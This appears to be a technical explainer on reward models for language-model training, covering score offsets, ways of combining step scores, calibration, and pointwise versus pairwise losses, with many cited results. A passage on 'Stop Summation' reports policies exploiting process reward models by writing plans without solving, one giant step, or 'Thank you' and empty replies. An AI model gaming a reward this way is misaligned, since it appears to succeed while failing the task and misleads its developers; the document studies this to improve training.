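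Offsets also cause trouble when developers combine several reward models. One cautious approach is to give each response its lowest score from any model, so that a policy can't succeed by exploiting the errors of only one. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the minimum and the median are meaningless if the models have different offsets. Suppose one model gives responses A and B scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and another gives them 0 and 1. The minimum scores are 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so B ranks higher. Adding an offset of 10 to the second model's scores would make them 10 and 11. The minimum scores would then be 2.0 and 0.5, so A would rank higher and the second model would have no influence. Averaging the models' scores avoids this problem, because an offset raises the averages of A and B equally.

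### Choosing a zero point

The simplest remedy is to shift all the scores by the same amount after training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the OpenAI researchers shifted them so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' example answers. A score of 0 then represents the average reference answer, but the differences between prompts remain. If the reference answer scores 101 on the sky question and 1 on a tax question, subtracting their average of 51 gives 50 and −50.

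Centring the scores separately for each prompt removes the offset completely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt, which stabilises reinforcement learning. A response that scores 0 is then about as good as the policy's average response. This is enough for training the policy, but 0 is a poor threshold for accepting responses, because some will score above average even if the policy is very bad at the task.

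Developers can also set the level during training. *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty proportional to (r_w + r_l)², which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. The squared sum is 81 for scores of 5 and 4, and zero for 0.5 and −0.5, although the margin is 1 in both cases. Because the penalty depends only on the sum, it doesn't restrict the margin. TRL, a software library for training language models, has a similar option, which the *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes as a penalty on non-zero mean rewards.

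*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a paper on training the ChatGLM chat models, reports that the distribution of scores fluctuated a lot during training. To counter this, it adds a loss term that penalises the square of each score, which acts as a Gaussian prior with a mean of zero. Since r_w² + r_l² = 2a² + m²/2, the term penalises a large margin m as well as an average a far from zero. That may be useful when raters agree, because the contrastive loss alone would keep widening the margin indefinitely.

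These penalties make scores more comparable between models, which is why *Helping or Herding?* uses one for ensembles. But they don't add information about quality, because they pull the average score of every pair towards zero, whether the pair contains two excellent explanations or two absurd ones.

A reference response can provide some of that information. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the score with

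log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

where r_ref(x) is a reference score based on generated responses to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same offset, so it cancels. What remains is the log of the predicted probability that the response beats the reference. It can't rise above zero, so a policy gains little from improving answers that are already well ahead. Going from 2 points below the reference to level with it adds 1.43, while going from 2 points above to 5 above adds only 0.12.

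In the paper's tests on a helpfulness task, neither subtracting the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid improved alignment by itself. Applying only the log-sigmoid is the same as using a reference of 0 for every prompt. If 0 is far above a prompt's scores, the log-sigmoid leaves them almost unchanged. If 0 is far below them, the rewards flatten out before the policy has improved much.

A reference answer is useful as an acceptance threshold only if a person has checked that it is acceptable. Otherwise, comparing a new answer with it only picks the better of two answers of unknown quality.

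The most direct remedy is to add absolute labels. *Helping or Herding?* notes that developers can also train reward models on pointwise data, such as labels for whether a single response is toxic or factual. Adding a pointwise loss on some responses makes the total loss depend on the level of their scores. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses to different prompts, which would link the prompts' offsets but leave one constant shared by all of them. A few absolute labels could determine that constant.

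The order of training may matter, though. NVIDIA trained its best reward model first on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences, and the plain pairwise loss wouldn't stop the overall level of the model's scores from drifting in the second stage. RewardBench wouldn't reveal such a drift because it tests only rankings.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst step

The proof that offsets are harmless in reinforcement learning assumes that the policy can't influence the prompt. The proof doesn't apply to step scores, because their offsets depend on the prefix, and the policy writes all of the prefix except the prompt. The policy also controls the number of steps.

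Suppose each step's score includes an offset of c = 0.5 and the algorithm adds up the scores. An eight-step solution gains 8 × 0.5 = 4 from the offset alone, and a four-step solution gains 2. A policy could therefore raise its total score by splitting every line in two, without reasoning any better. With a negative offset, it would raise its total by skipping steps.

A contrastive loss on alternative steps after the same prefix doesn't constrain c. The pointwise loss does, but adding up the resulting probabilities is still unsafe because they are all positive, so each extra step increases the total.

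| How to combine the scores | Four steps at 0.95 each | Eight steps at 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.80 | 7.60 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the step scores has the opposite effect and penalises length. This is right if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are, because the product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct, and longer solutions have more chances for a mistake. But errors in the probabilities also compound. If the network gives each of eight steps a probability of 0.95 when the true value is 0.90, the product is 0.66 instead of 0.43. The product also depends on how finely the policy divides its work into lines, unless the network gives higher probabilities to smaller steps.

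The minimum is the score of a solution's worst step, so adding high-scoring steps doesn't raise it. Adding correct steps can still lower it, because the network may score them wrongly. If the network gives a correct step a very low score 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, they will affect 19% of correct four-step solutions and 34% of correct eight-step ones.

### What happened when a policy maximised the sum

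In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared using the sum and the minimum of step rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K as a step classifier, then used it to train language models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by adding up the rewards from that step to the end. Cheng and colleagues tried the minimum instead because, according to them, researchers typically use it when choosing among finished solutions with process reward models.

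For example, suppose the reward model scores the three lines of the faulty pens solution 0.9, −0.6 and 0.8. The last line, "So the pens cost $6", gets a high score because it follows from the line before.

| Line | Score | Value with the sum | Value with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12/3 = 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 × 2 = 6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| So the pens cost $6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

With the sum, the incorrect line has a positive value because the next line's score more than offsets its own. With the minimum, the incorrect line and every line before it get the worst score as their value, while later lines get zero. To avoid rewriting the training algorithm, Cheng and colleagues multiplied each score by a weight close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others, then added up the results as usual.

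Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.5% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks before this training. With summed rewards, training collapsed at the 25th update, and by the 80th the average had fallen to about 30%. With the minimum, the best saved version reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model trained only on whether the final answers were correct. Training with the minimum also took only about 30% as many updates as training on final answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks.

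The reward model gave good scores to "thinking" steps, which plan a solution without carrying it out, and low scores to incorrect calculations. The collapsed policy learned to write thinking steps and stop before solving the problem, rather than simply to write longer solutions. This is consistent with summing the step scores, since planning steps earned rewards with less risk of a penalty.

Cheng and colleagues also saw the opposite problem when they subtracted the average step reward of other responses from every step. The subtraction acted like a negative offset that took more from longer solutions, and the policy eventually put its whole solution into one enormous step.

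The minimum delayed this kind of exploitation but didn't prevent it. Around update 270, the rewards from the process reward model kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to write irrelevant responses such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for the first step couldn't reflect the fact that no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on the process reward model.

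Checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems reduced the exploitation and raised the main model's average to 53.3%, 5 points above final-answer training. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. On two other starting models, the combination beat final-answer rewards by 3.8 and 2.7 points. The advantage seems real, but the 5-point gain probably overstates it.

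### Are the probabilities accurate?

Multiplying step scores together or applying a threshold to them requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of steps scored 0.8 should be correct. The pointwise loss encourages this on the training data, but the scores may be badly wrong for harder problems or for solutions written by a different model.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested calibration for a related question, whether the model writing a solution will reach the right answer. They sampled continuations from partial solutions by six language models and compared the success rates with the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used process reward model. Their main measure, expected calibration error, sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between the mean score and the success rate in each bin.

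| Model writing the solutions | MATH500, original scores | MATH500, recalibrated | AIME 2024–25, original scores | AIME 2024–25, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

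The original scores were mostly too high, especially on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On those problems, they were off by 24 to 51 percentage points on average.

A weak model may fail to finish a solution even after a correct step, so this doesn't show that the network was equally bad at judging steps. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model receives no information about which model is writing. The errors therefore combine ordinary overconfidence with a mismatch between two meanings of the score, and the experiment doesn't separate these two sources of error.

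Park and colleagues recalibrated the scores by replacing the output layer and training the new one on continuations from the model that would write the solutions. Simpler corrections that stretch or shift all the scores in the same way worked less well, because the size of the error varied from problem to problem. The error for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME was near zero, but that model solves only 0.4% of the problems. A network that always predicted failure would also be almost perfectly calibrated, a weakness of the measure that Park and colleagues acknowledge.

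Accurate probabilities make it possible to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for at least one success with probability C is

log(1 − C)/log(1 − p)

rounded up. For a 99% chance of at least one success, that means 2 attempts if p is 0.95, and 44 if p is 0.1. A network that predicts 0.95 when the truth is 0.1 would stop after 2 attempts, with only a 19% chance of having found a correct solution.

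Park and colleagues saw this failure on MATH500. Llama-3.1-8B solved 46.6% of the problems with one attempt and 64.4% with the best of 64. When the original scores determined the number of attempts, the system made about one per problem and solved 46.7%. With recalibrated scores, it used 36% of the full budget and solved 62.2%. They still used the original scores to pick the best of those attempts, since ranking them doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

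## If whole responses can be marked right or wrong, does pairing them still help?

The answer to the pens problem is $8, so a program can mark every solution right or wrong. Suppose a language model writes six solutions and four of them end in $8. A developer can train a reward model on the six marks with the pointwise loss, or pair each correct solution with each incorrect one, which makes eight pairs, and use the contrastive loss. The solutions and marks are the same either way, so any difference between the two reward models comes from the loss.

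### Training on the marks

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier directly on the marks. They generated the solutions with a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on GSM8K for only two passes through the data, because longer training made the solutions less varied. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 solutions helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. With few training problems, the verifier didn't help at all, probably because it overfitted to the correct answers before it learned to recognize good reasoning.

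Lambert's *Reward Modeling* gives two ways to write the loss for a model that, like this verifier, makes a prediction after every token. The first calculates the cross-entropy at each token against the solution's label and averages the results. The second averages the raw scores and then applies the sigmoid once. A single low score in a correct solution raises the loss more in the first version. If the solution had only two tokens, with raw scores of 4 and −2, the loss would be 1.07 in the first version and 0.31 in the second.

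Cobbe and colleagues also tried a verifier that makes a single prediction at the end of the solution. It learned faster but soon overfitted, and the token-by-token verifier overtook it. They suggest that predicting throughout the solution encourages the network to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the final answer. At test time, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400 and then fell, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

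### Turning the marks into pairs

The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes the opposite approach. Each training problem comes with six responses, of which k are correct, and the loss covers every pair of a correct and an incorrect response:

−1/(k(6 − k)) · Σ log σ(r_correct − r_incorrect)

If a problem has six responses and three are correct, pairing each correct response with each incorrect one makes nine pairs. If only one is correct, there are five pairs. The fraction in front of the loss gives both problems the same total weight. As with InstructGPT, the network processes each response only once, however many pairs it appears in.

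*AceMath* (2024), a paper on a family of mathematics models, uses the same loss. Its developers collected four solutions from each of 14 language models for about 350,000 problems. A program marked the solutions by comparing their final answers with those of GPT-4o-mini. Such programs sometimes reject a correct answer because it is in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2.

Pairing multiplies these mistakes. With three responses marked correct and three marked incorrect, one wrong mark affects a sixth of the labels but a third of the pairs. If 5% of the "correct" marks and 5% of the "incorrect" marks are wrong, nearly 10% of the pairs are faulty. Most of the faulty pairs contain two correct or two incorrect responses, so training pushes apart two scores that should be similar.

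To reduce the problem, the AceMath developers scored the solutions with an existing reward model. They drew the correct solutions from the 14 highest-scoring ones and the incorrect solutions from the 14 lowest-scoring ones. This leaves out high-scoring solutions that the program marked as incorrect, which are the most likely to have been mismarked. This selection raised the smaller reward model's average accuracy from 67.07% to 67.41%.

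### In theory, the marks are enough

Statisticians call the task of scoring correct items above incorrect ones bipartite ranking. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* analyses it using η, the probability that an item's label is positive given its observed features. For solutions marked right or wrong, η is the probability that a solution is correct given its text.

If two solutions have probabilities η₁ and η₂ of being correct, ranking the first higher is a mistake when only the second is correct, which has probability (1 − η₁)η₂. Ranking the second higher is a mistake with probability η₁(1 − η₂). The second probability minus the first is η₁ − η₂, so the best ranking puts the solution with the larger η first. The output that minimises the cross-entropy is η, so a network that minimises this pointwise loss perfectly also ranks solutions as well as possible, without training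 on pairs.

Real networks are imperfect, but a version of the result still holds. Suppose the network outputs p₁ and p₂ and so ranks the two solutions the wrong way round. The true gap between η₁ and η₂ can then be no larger than the two errors, |p₁ − η₁| and |p₂ − η₂|, added together. Averaged over random pairs, the extra ranking mistakes are at most twice the average error in the probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that average error to √(R/2), where R is how far the cross-entropy is above its minimum. So

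extra ranking mistakes ≤ √(2R)

If R is 0.005, the share of random pairs that the network misorders is at most 10 percentage points higher than the best possible ranking's share. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) describes an earlier bound of this kind for a version of the logistic loss (another name for the cross-entropy used here) that gives correct and incorrect items equal weight. It then proves bounds for a broad class of other pointwise losses. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) applies the same idea to ranking several possible labels for one item.

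Pairing adds nothing when data is unlimited and the network is flexible enough. If it helps in practice, it must be because the data or the network is limited.

### What pairing ignores

The bound applies to random pairs of solutions, and most of these pairs contain solutions to two different problems. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model has to rank solutions to the same problem, and a network can be useless at this even if it ranks random pairs well.

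Suppose half the problems are easy, with 90% of solutions correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A network that can tell easy problems from hard ones but ignores the solution can output 0.9 for every solution to an easy problem and 0.1 for every solution to a hard one. Its pointwise loss is 0.33, less than half the 0.69 it would get by always outputting 0.5. It scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one 81% of the time and ties another 18% of the time. But it gives all solutions to the same problem the same score, so using the network for best-of-N is no better than picking at random.

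Recognising the problem does not reduce this network's contrastive loss. Every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69, so the network can reduce the loss only by finding differences between the solutions. This is the best argument for pairing when absolute labels are available.

The drawback of pairing is that the reward model doesn't learn the base rate, the share of solutions to a problem that are correct, so you can't tell from its scores how many solutions to sample.

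Pairing also wastes every problem whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect. If each of N solutions is correct with probability p, the chance of getting at least one of each kind is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N:

| Share of solutions that are correct | 2 solutions | 8 solutions | 64 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 90% or 10% | 18% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% or 1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

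As a language model improves, more problems in a fixed set move towards the 99% row, and pairing wastes more of the data. AceMath dropped these problems, which may also have removed some bad labels, because when solutions from many different models all differ from GPT-4o-mini's answer, that answer may be wrong.

### Which loss chooses better solutions?

The same paper compares the losses. For each problem in seven benchmarks, the reward model chose the best of eight solutions, and the developers averaged the results over 100 random draws. The 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 69.53% with the contrastive loss and 68.66% with cross-entropy. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.41% with the contrastive loss and just under 67% with either cross-entropy or squared error.

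Pairing's advantage is less than one point, and the conditions favoured it. The test measures only how well the model ranks solutions to the same problem, and the training data left out the problems that only a pointwise loss could have used. Starting from a different mathematics model lowered accuracy by 0.44 to 0.48 points, so the choice of loss function mattered about as much as the choice of starting model.

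Pairing takes more computation unless the developer processes all of a problem's pairs together. Three correct and three incorrect responses make nine pairs, so processing each pair separately means scoring 18 responses instead of six. *AceMath* reports that this method reached similar accuracy but took 3.7 times as long to train. The classifier took 3.8 times as long, which the paper attributes to data organised in groups of six. A classifier needs to process each response only once, so a better implementation could probably avoid the extra time.

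### Step scores without step labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, compared contrastive and pointwise losses in an unusual kind of reward model that also produces step scores. They marked eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems by the final answer alone. Instead of adding an output layer, they used the score implied by direct preference optimisation:

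β log(π(solution)/π_ref(solution))

Here π is the language model being trained and π_ref is the model it started from. The contrastive version trains π to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. The pointwise version passes each score through a sigmoid and compares the result with that solution's own right-or-wrong mark.

The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each step gets its own score without anyone having to mark the steps. Suppose training has made the model twice as likely to write 12/3 = 4 and one-fifth as likely to write 4 × 2 = 6. With β = 1, the first step scores log 2 = 0.69 and the second log 0.2 = −1.61, for a total of −0.92.

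Yuan and colleagues prove that the total up to any step equals

β log E[e^(r/β)]

where r is the score of the finished solution and the average is over the ways π_ref might continue. This is a compromise between two ways of scoring a step by sampled continuations. It approaches the average score of the continuations when β is large and the best score when β is small.

However, the formula holds for any two language models, even ones that have never seen a correct solution, because it follows from probabilities summing to 1. It relates the step scores to the solution scores but doesn't show that either set is accurate.

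For evidence, we have to look at the tests. Yuan and colleagues used the reward models to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to problems from MATH-500, written by three different language models. A solution's score was that of its worst step. The table averages the nine results:

| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No choice, one solution | 39.1% |
| Probabilities from the untrained Llama model | 45.8% |
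| *Math-Shepherd*, trained on sampled step labels | 47.8% |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4% |
| Cross-entropy, with correct and incorrect solutions balanced for each problem | 49.0% |
| Contrastive loss | 50.4% |

The contrastive loss beat plain cross-entropy in eight of the nine settings. Balancing correct and incorrect solutions within each problem closed part of the gap, while balancing them only across the whole dataset lowered the average to 47.8%. This fits the worry about base rates, because a network can't reduce its loss by recognising easy problems if half the solutions to every problem are correct. For solutions by the strongest model, which has 70 billion parameters, balancing within each problem recovered 2.6 of the 3.5 points between the two losses. But it made the results worse for the weakest model, so the base-rate explanation is plausible but far from proven.

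The scoring formula also puts cross-entropy at a disadvantage. Suppose 90% of the starting model's solutions to a problem are correct. Training can raise their total probability only from 0.9 to 1, so their scores can hardly rise above zero on average. Minimizing cross-entropy requires large positive scores, which an ordinary classifier could give. Part of the two-point gap may therefore come from the formula rather than the loss.

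Cross-entropy did better when data were scarce. It improved on unaided sampling even with one solution per problem, which is too few to form a pair. With two solutions per problem, the contrastive model was undertrained, partly because many problems had two correct or two incorrect solutions and so gave no pair to train on.

Cross-entropy also came first when Yuan and colleagues combined the scores with majority voting, adding up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. The overall level of the scores can change which answer wins. If three solutions ending in $8 score 1 each and two ending in $6 score 2 each, $6 wins by 4 to 3. Adding 2 to every score makes $8 win by 9 to 8. A loss that sets the level may therefore have an advantage, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

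The step scores were good enough to compete with a model trained on step labels. Reproducing *Math-Shepherd*, with its sampled continuations, took about 39 times as much computing as training the cross-entropy model. Further training on those step labels didn't improve the contrastive model, although Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that a different training method might have made better use of them. Zheng and colleagues list several later attempts to avoid step labels, including FreePRM, which estimates the labels from whether the final answer is correct.

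### Turning preferences into marks

Sun and colleagues did the reverse, splitting preference pairs into individually labeled responses. Their classifier learns to predict whether a response won or lost from that response alone, without the one it was paired with.

The classifier estimates the probability that a response beats a randomly chosen opponent. Suppose a response with a true reward of 2 meets opponents with rewards of 0 and 3 equally often. The Bradley–Terry model gives it an 88% chance against the first and 27% against the second, so it wins 57% of the time, and its log odds are 0.30. A response with a reward of 3 would win 73% of the time, with log odds of 0.98. The classifier ranks the two responses correctly, which is enough for best-of-N sampling, but it shrinks the gap between their scores from 1 to about 0.67.

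A response can still win its pair without being good. Each pair contributes one win and one loss, so half of every prompt's labels are wins, however good or bad its responses are. A classifier trained on these labels can't learn what share of a prompt's responses are good, but this also keeps differences in that share from interfering with what it does learn.

Sun and colleagues tested the two losses in more than 12,000 runs, using responses from six language models to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They simulated the rater with an existing reward model. The simulated rater picked the better response with probability σ(β × the difference in reward), so a lower β means noisier labels. The reward models they trained were small networks that took fixed representations of the responses as input. They used each one to select the best of 500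 responses, then scored the selections with the existing reward model.

With 40,000 pairs, the contrastive loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifier did better as the error rate rose towards 38%. Human preference data may well be noisy enough to favour the classifier. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is the rate we would expect if each of them independently gave the wrong answer in about 16% of cases.

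The classifier also did better at every amount of data tested, from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. But all of those runs used β = 1, which makes the labels noisy. In Sun and colleagues' simplified example, with the variance in quality set to 1, about a third of the labels are wrong at that β. The runs therefore don't show that the classifier needs less data when the labels are clean.

The result is surprising because the simulated rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The contrastive loss was based on the correct model of the noise but still performed worse, so the cause must lie in how the networks learned from limited data. It is unclear whether the same would happen in ordinary RLHF, where developers train the whole language model instead of a small network on fixed representations.

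Sun and colleagues also tested pairs of responses to different prompts, and these produced better reward models than pairs of responses to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the same-prompt responses were similar in quality. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses, the reward models often failed to improve on the original language model. When they paired the best with the worst, switching to different prompts made little difference. But the rater was simulated, so these results don't show that people can reliably compare responses to different prompts.

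### When a program can check the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that marks each response right or wrong. A reward model trained on the same marks could at best reproduce them, and the policy might learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert now describes outcome reward models as relatively niche, with less support in open-source RLHF tools than Bradley–Terry models.

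This works only if the program is reliable and checks what the developer cares about. A program that rejects 0.5 when the key has 1/2 marks a correct solution wrong. One that checks only the final answer accepts invalid reasoning, such as 12 − 4 = 8, when the final answer is right. A program also can't easily tell whether a correct explanation of the sky suits a five-year-old.

A program that needs an answer key also can't check answers to a new problem whose answer nobody knows. In AceMath's tests, a perfect checker would have found a correct solution among the eight for 77.2% of problems. The best reward model chose correctly for 69.5% and majority voting for 65.0%, so the reward model closed a little over a third of the gap between majority voting and a perfect checker. Code tests and formal proof checkers can work without a reference solution. Where they cover everything that matters,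 they can replace the reward model both in training and in choosing answers.

Like pairing, even a perfect checker often provides no training signal when every response to a prompt deserves the same mark. Many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract the average reward of the responses to a prompt, so if eight solutions are all correct or all wrong, every reward becomes zero and the policy learns nothing from them. An outcome reward model would still give the eight solutions different scores, but those differences may just be the model's errors.

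## Can steps be trained on comparisons as well?

Reward models learned step scores from comparisons years before anyone labelled the steps of a mathematical solution. In the robot and Atari experiments of 2017, the policy needed a reward at every moment, but the contractors only compared short clips. Christiano and colleagues had the reward model score every moment, added up the scores within each clip, and applied the contrastive loss to the two totals:

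−log σ(R_w − R_l)

Here R_w is the total for the preferred clip and R_l is the total for the other. They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of choosing either clip between 5% and 95%, however far apart the totals are.

### Which step deserves the credit?

Comparing two clips by their total scores doesn't reveal which step made one better, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of any single step in the preferred clip is −(1 − σ(R_w − R_l)), where R_w and R_l are the total scores of the preferred and rejected clips. This value is the same for every step in the preferred clip.

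Suppose we trained a model this way on two solutions to the pens problem. The preferred solution has the lines 12 × 2 = 24 and 24/3 = 8. The other has the lines 12/3 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 6. If all four lines start with a score of 0, training pushes both lines of the first solution up with a strength of 0.5 and both lines of the second down equally hard, even though 12/3 = 4 is correct. Only other comparisons can correct this error. If 12/3 = 4 also appears in many winning solutions, those pairs push its score back up, and the network gradually learns that 4 × 2 = 6 is the wrong line.

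Shorter clips make it clearer which steps led to a rater's preference, but they are harder to judge. When Christiano and colleagues tried single frames on the robot tasks, they found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. Raters also needed time to understand the situation in a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to clip length.

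The method was safer for clips than it would be for written solutions, because the two clips in a pair were equally long. Written solutions differ in length, so adding a constant to every line's score would change the difference between their totals. If the winning solutions happened to be longer, a model trained on totals could therefore lower its loss by learning to reward length.

### Do people judge rewards or prospects?

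Adding up rewards assumes that people judge a clip by what happens in it, but they might judge it by what it is likely to lead to. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with Enduro, an Atari driving game, raters tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and a policy trained on their choices did better than one trained on the game's real reward.

Knox and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people judge clips by regret, which is how much worse the decisions in a clip are than the best available ones. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which two clips both have a summed reward of −2, but one has a regret of 4. These numbers would fit a robot that loses a point with every move. In the clip with a regret of 4, it takes two moves away from its goal, so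 it has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. If it took two moves towards the goal in the other clip, most people would prefer that clip, but a model based on summed reward would predict an even split.

For whole responses, the distinction disappears. In the regret model, the value of a clip is the sum of its steps' advantages, where the advantage of a step is

reward of the step + value of the position after it − value of the position before it

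The "value" of a position is the most reward that can still follow. When we add up the advantages, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the summed reward plus the value at the end minus the value at the start. Two complete answers to one prompt have the same starting value, which cancels when we compare them, and their end values are zero because no reward follows. The comparison therefore depends only on the summed rewards. This agrees with *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which reports that the main method of RLHF for language models can be derived from either assumption.

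The distinction between regret and summed reward matters when people compare fragments, such as clips or single steps. If people judge fragments by regret, a model trained on their comparisons learns which steps make success more likely, and a developer would be wrong to treat its scores as ordinary rewards. Knox and colleagues found that regret described human preferences better than summed reward and led to better reward functions. But they left tests with deep networks to future work, and summed reward remains popular partly because it is simpler to learn.

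### Two next steps after one prefix

Comparing steps avoids the credit assignment problem if both candidates continue the same prefix and differ only in the next step. In the pens problem, suppose the network scores 4 × 2 = 8 at 1.0 and 4 × 2 = 6 at 0.4, both after the line 12/3 = 4. The margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. Training pushes the correct line's score up and the incorrect line's score down, each with a strength of 0.35. The loss doesn't include a separate score for 12/3 = 4, so training can't push that score the wrong way, and any offset from the shared prefix cancels.

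Step labelling can supply preference pairs if annotators label several alternatives for the same step. The early phase of PRM800K included such alternatives, and Agrawal and colleagues extracted about 26,000 pairs from the dataset. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) write in *PSPO* that the annotation method for process reward models can't generate pairwise preference data, and that this rules out the Bradley–Terry model. Their claim holds when annotators mark one solution from top to bottom, because each prefix then has only one continuation. But they also cite Step-DPO, which optimises preferences between individual reasoning steps.

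### Pairs from a search tree

A developer can also generate the branches automatically. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from Go programs. At each point in a solution, a language model proposes several next steps, each with a piece of Python code, and the system keeps only the steps whose code runs. It then extends promising branches until they reach an answer. Each correct answer adds 1 to the total of every step on its path, and each wrong answer subtracts 1. Dividing a step's total by the number of times the search visited it gives the step's Q-value. A step that appears in six correct solutions and two incorrect ones has a total of 4 and a Q-value of 0.5.

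Guan and colleagues decided against training a network to predict these Q-values with squared error because the values are too imprecise. If half the solutions through a step succeed, the Q-value from 16 independent visits has a standard error of 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. Guan and colleagues argue that people would have similar trouble, since even an expert can't consistently tell the best of several correct steps from an average one. But the Q-values do reliably separate good steps from bad ones, which is enough for training on comparisons.

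For each step, they therefore paired each of the two candidates with the highest Q-values with each of the two with the lowest, making four pairs. The better candidates had to lead to a correct answer and the worse ones to an incorrect answer. All four candidates followed the same preceding steps, except at the final step. Identical reasoning rarely ends in different answers, so for that step the researchers compared complete correct and incorrect solutions. This is useful because a model that has only compared steps after the same prefix hasn't learned to choose between finished solutions.

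The resulting network, called a process preference model, can only output scores between −1 and 1, so the difference between two scores can't exceed 2. Unlike an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, it can't keep lowering its loss by pushing scores further apart.

To test the choice of loss, Guan and colleagues trained a second network on Q-values with squared error, and a third with the contrastive loss on whole solutions. The first two guided a tree search, while the third chose among finished solutions:

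| Benchmark | Whole solutions, contrastive | Steps, squared error | Steps, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 82.6 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Olympiad Bench | 55.1 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| College Math | 55.5 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Gaokao En 2023 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.5 |

Training on step comparisons beat training with squared error on all seven benchmarks, by 1.7 points on average. The consistency is more convincing than any single gap. On AIME, for example, 3.3 points is one problem out of 30. The much larger advantage over the whole-solution model reflects two changes, because that model was also used without tree search.

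This experiment leaves out the most common alternative, cross-entropy on correct-or-incorrect labels. Such labels would also have avoided the problem of imprecise Q-values. The result therefore supports comparisons over regression on noisy numbers, but it doesn't show whether comparisons are better than classification.

The quality of the search still matters when training on comparisons. In the first round of training, Guan and colleagues ran eight searches per problem, and a fixed policy guided by the resulting network scored 75.2% on MATH. The second round used 16 searches and a different policy to generate the data, and the same fixed policy scored 84.1% with the network from that round. They attribute the weak first result to unreliable Q-values.

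### Ranking the steps of a single solution

Growing a search tree for every problem takes a lot of compute. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, instead compare the steps within one solution. These steps can be compared despite their different prefixes because Li and Li redefine a step's score, or Q-value, as the log odds of eventually reaching the correct answer. (Guan and colleagues use the same term for an average of successes and failures.) All the steps of a solution share the same goal, so their Q-values are on a common scale.

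They derive the order of these values for an ideal policy, which usually continues correctly after a correct step but is much less likely to recover after an incorrect one. Each correct step raises the chance of success because it leaves one fewer opportunity to go wrong, while each further incorrect step lowers it. The last incorrect step therefore has the lowest value and the last correct step has the highest, with a large gap between the incorrect and correct steps.

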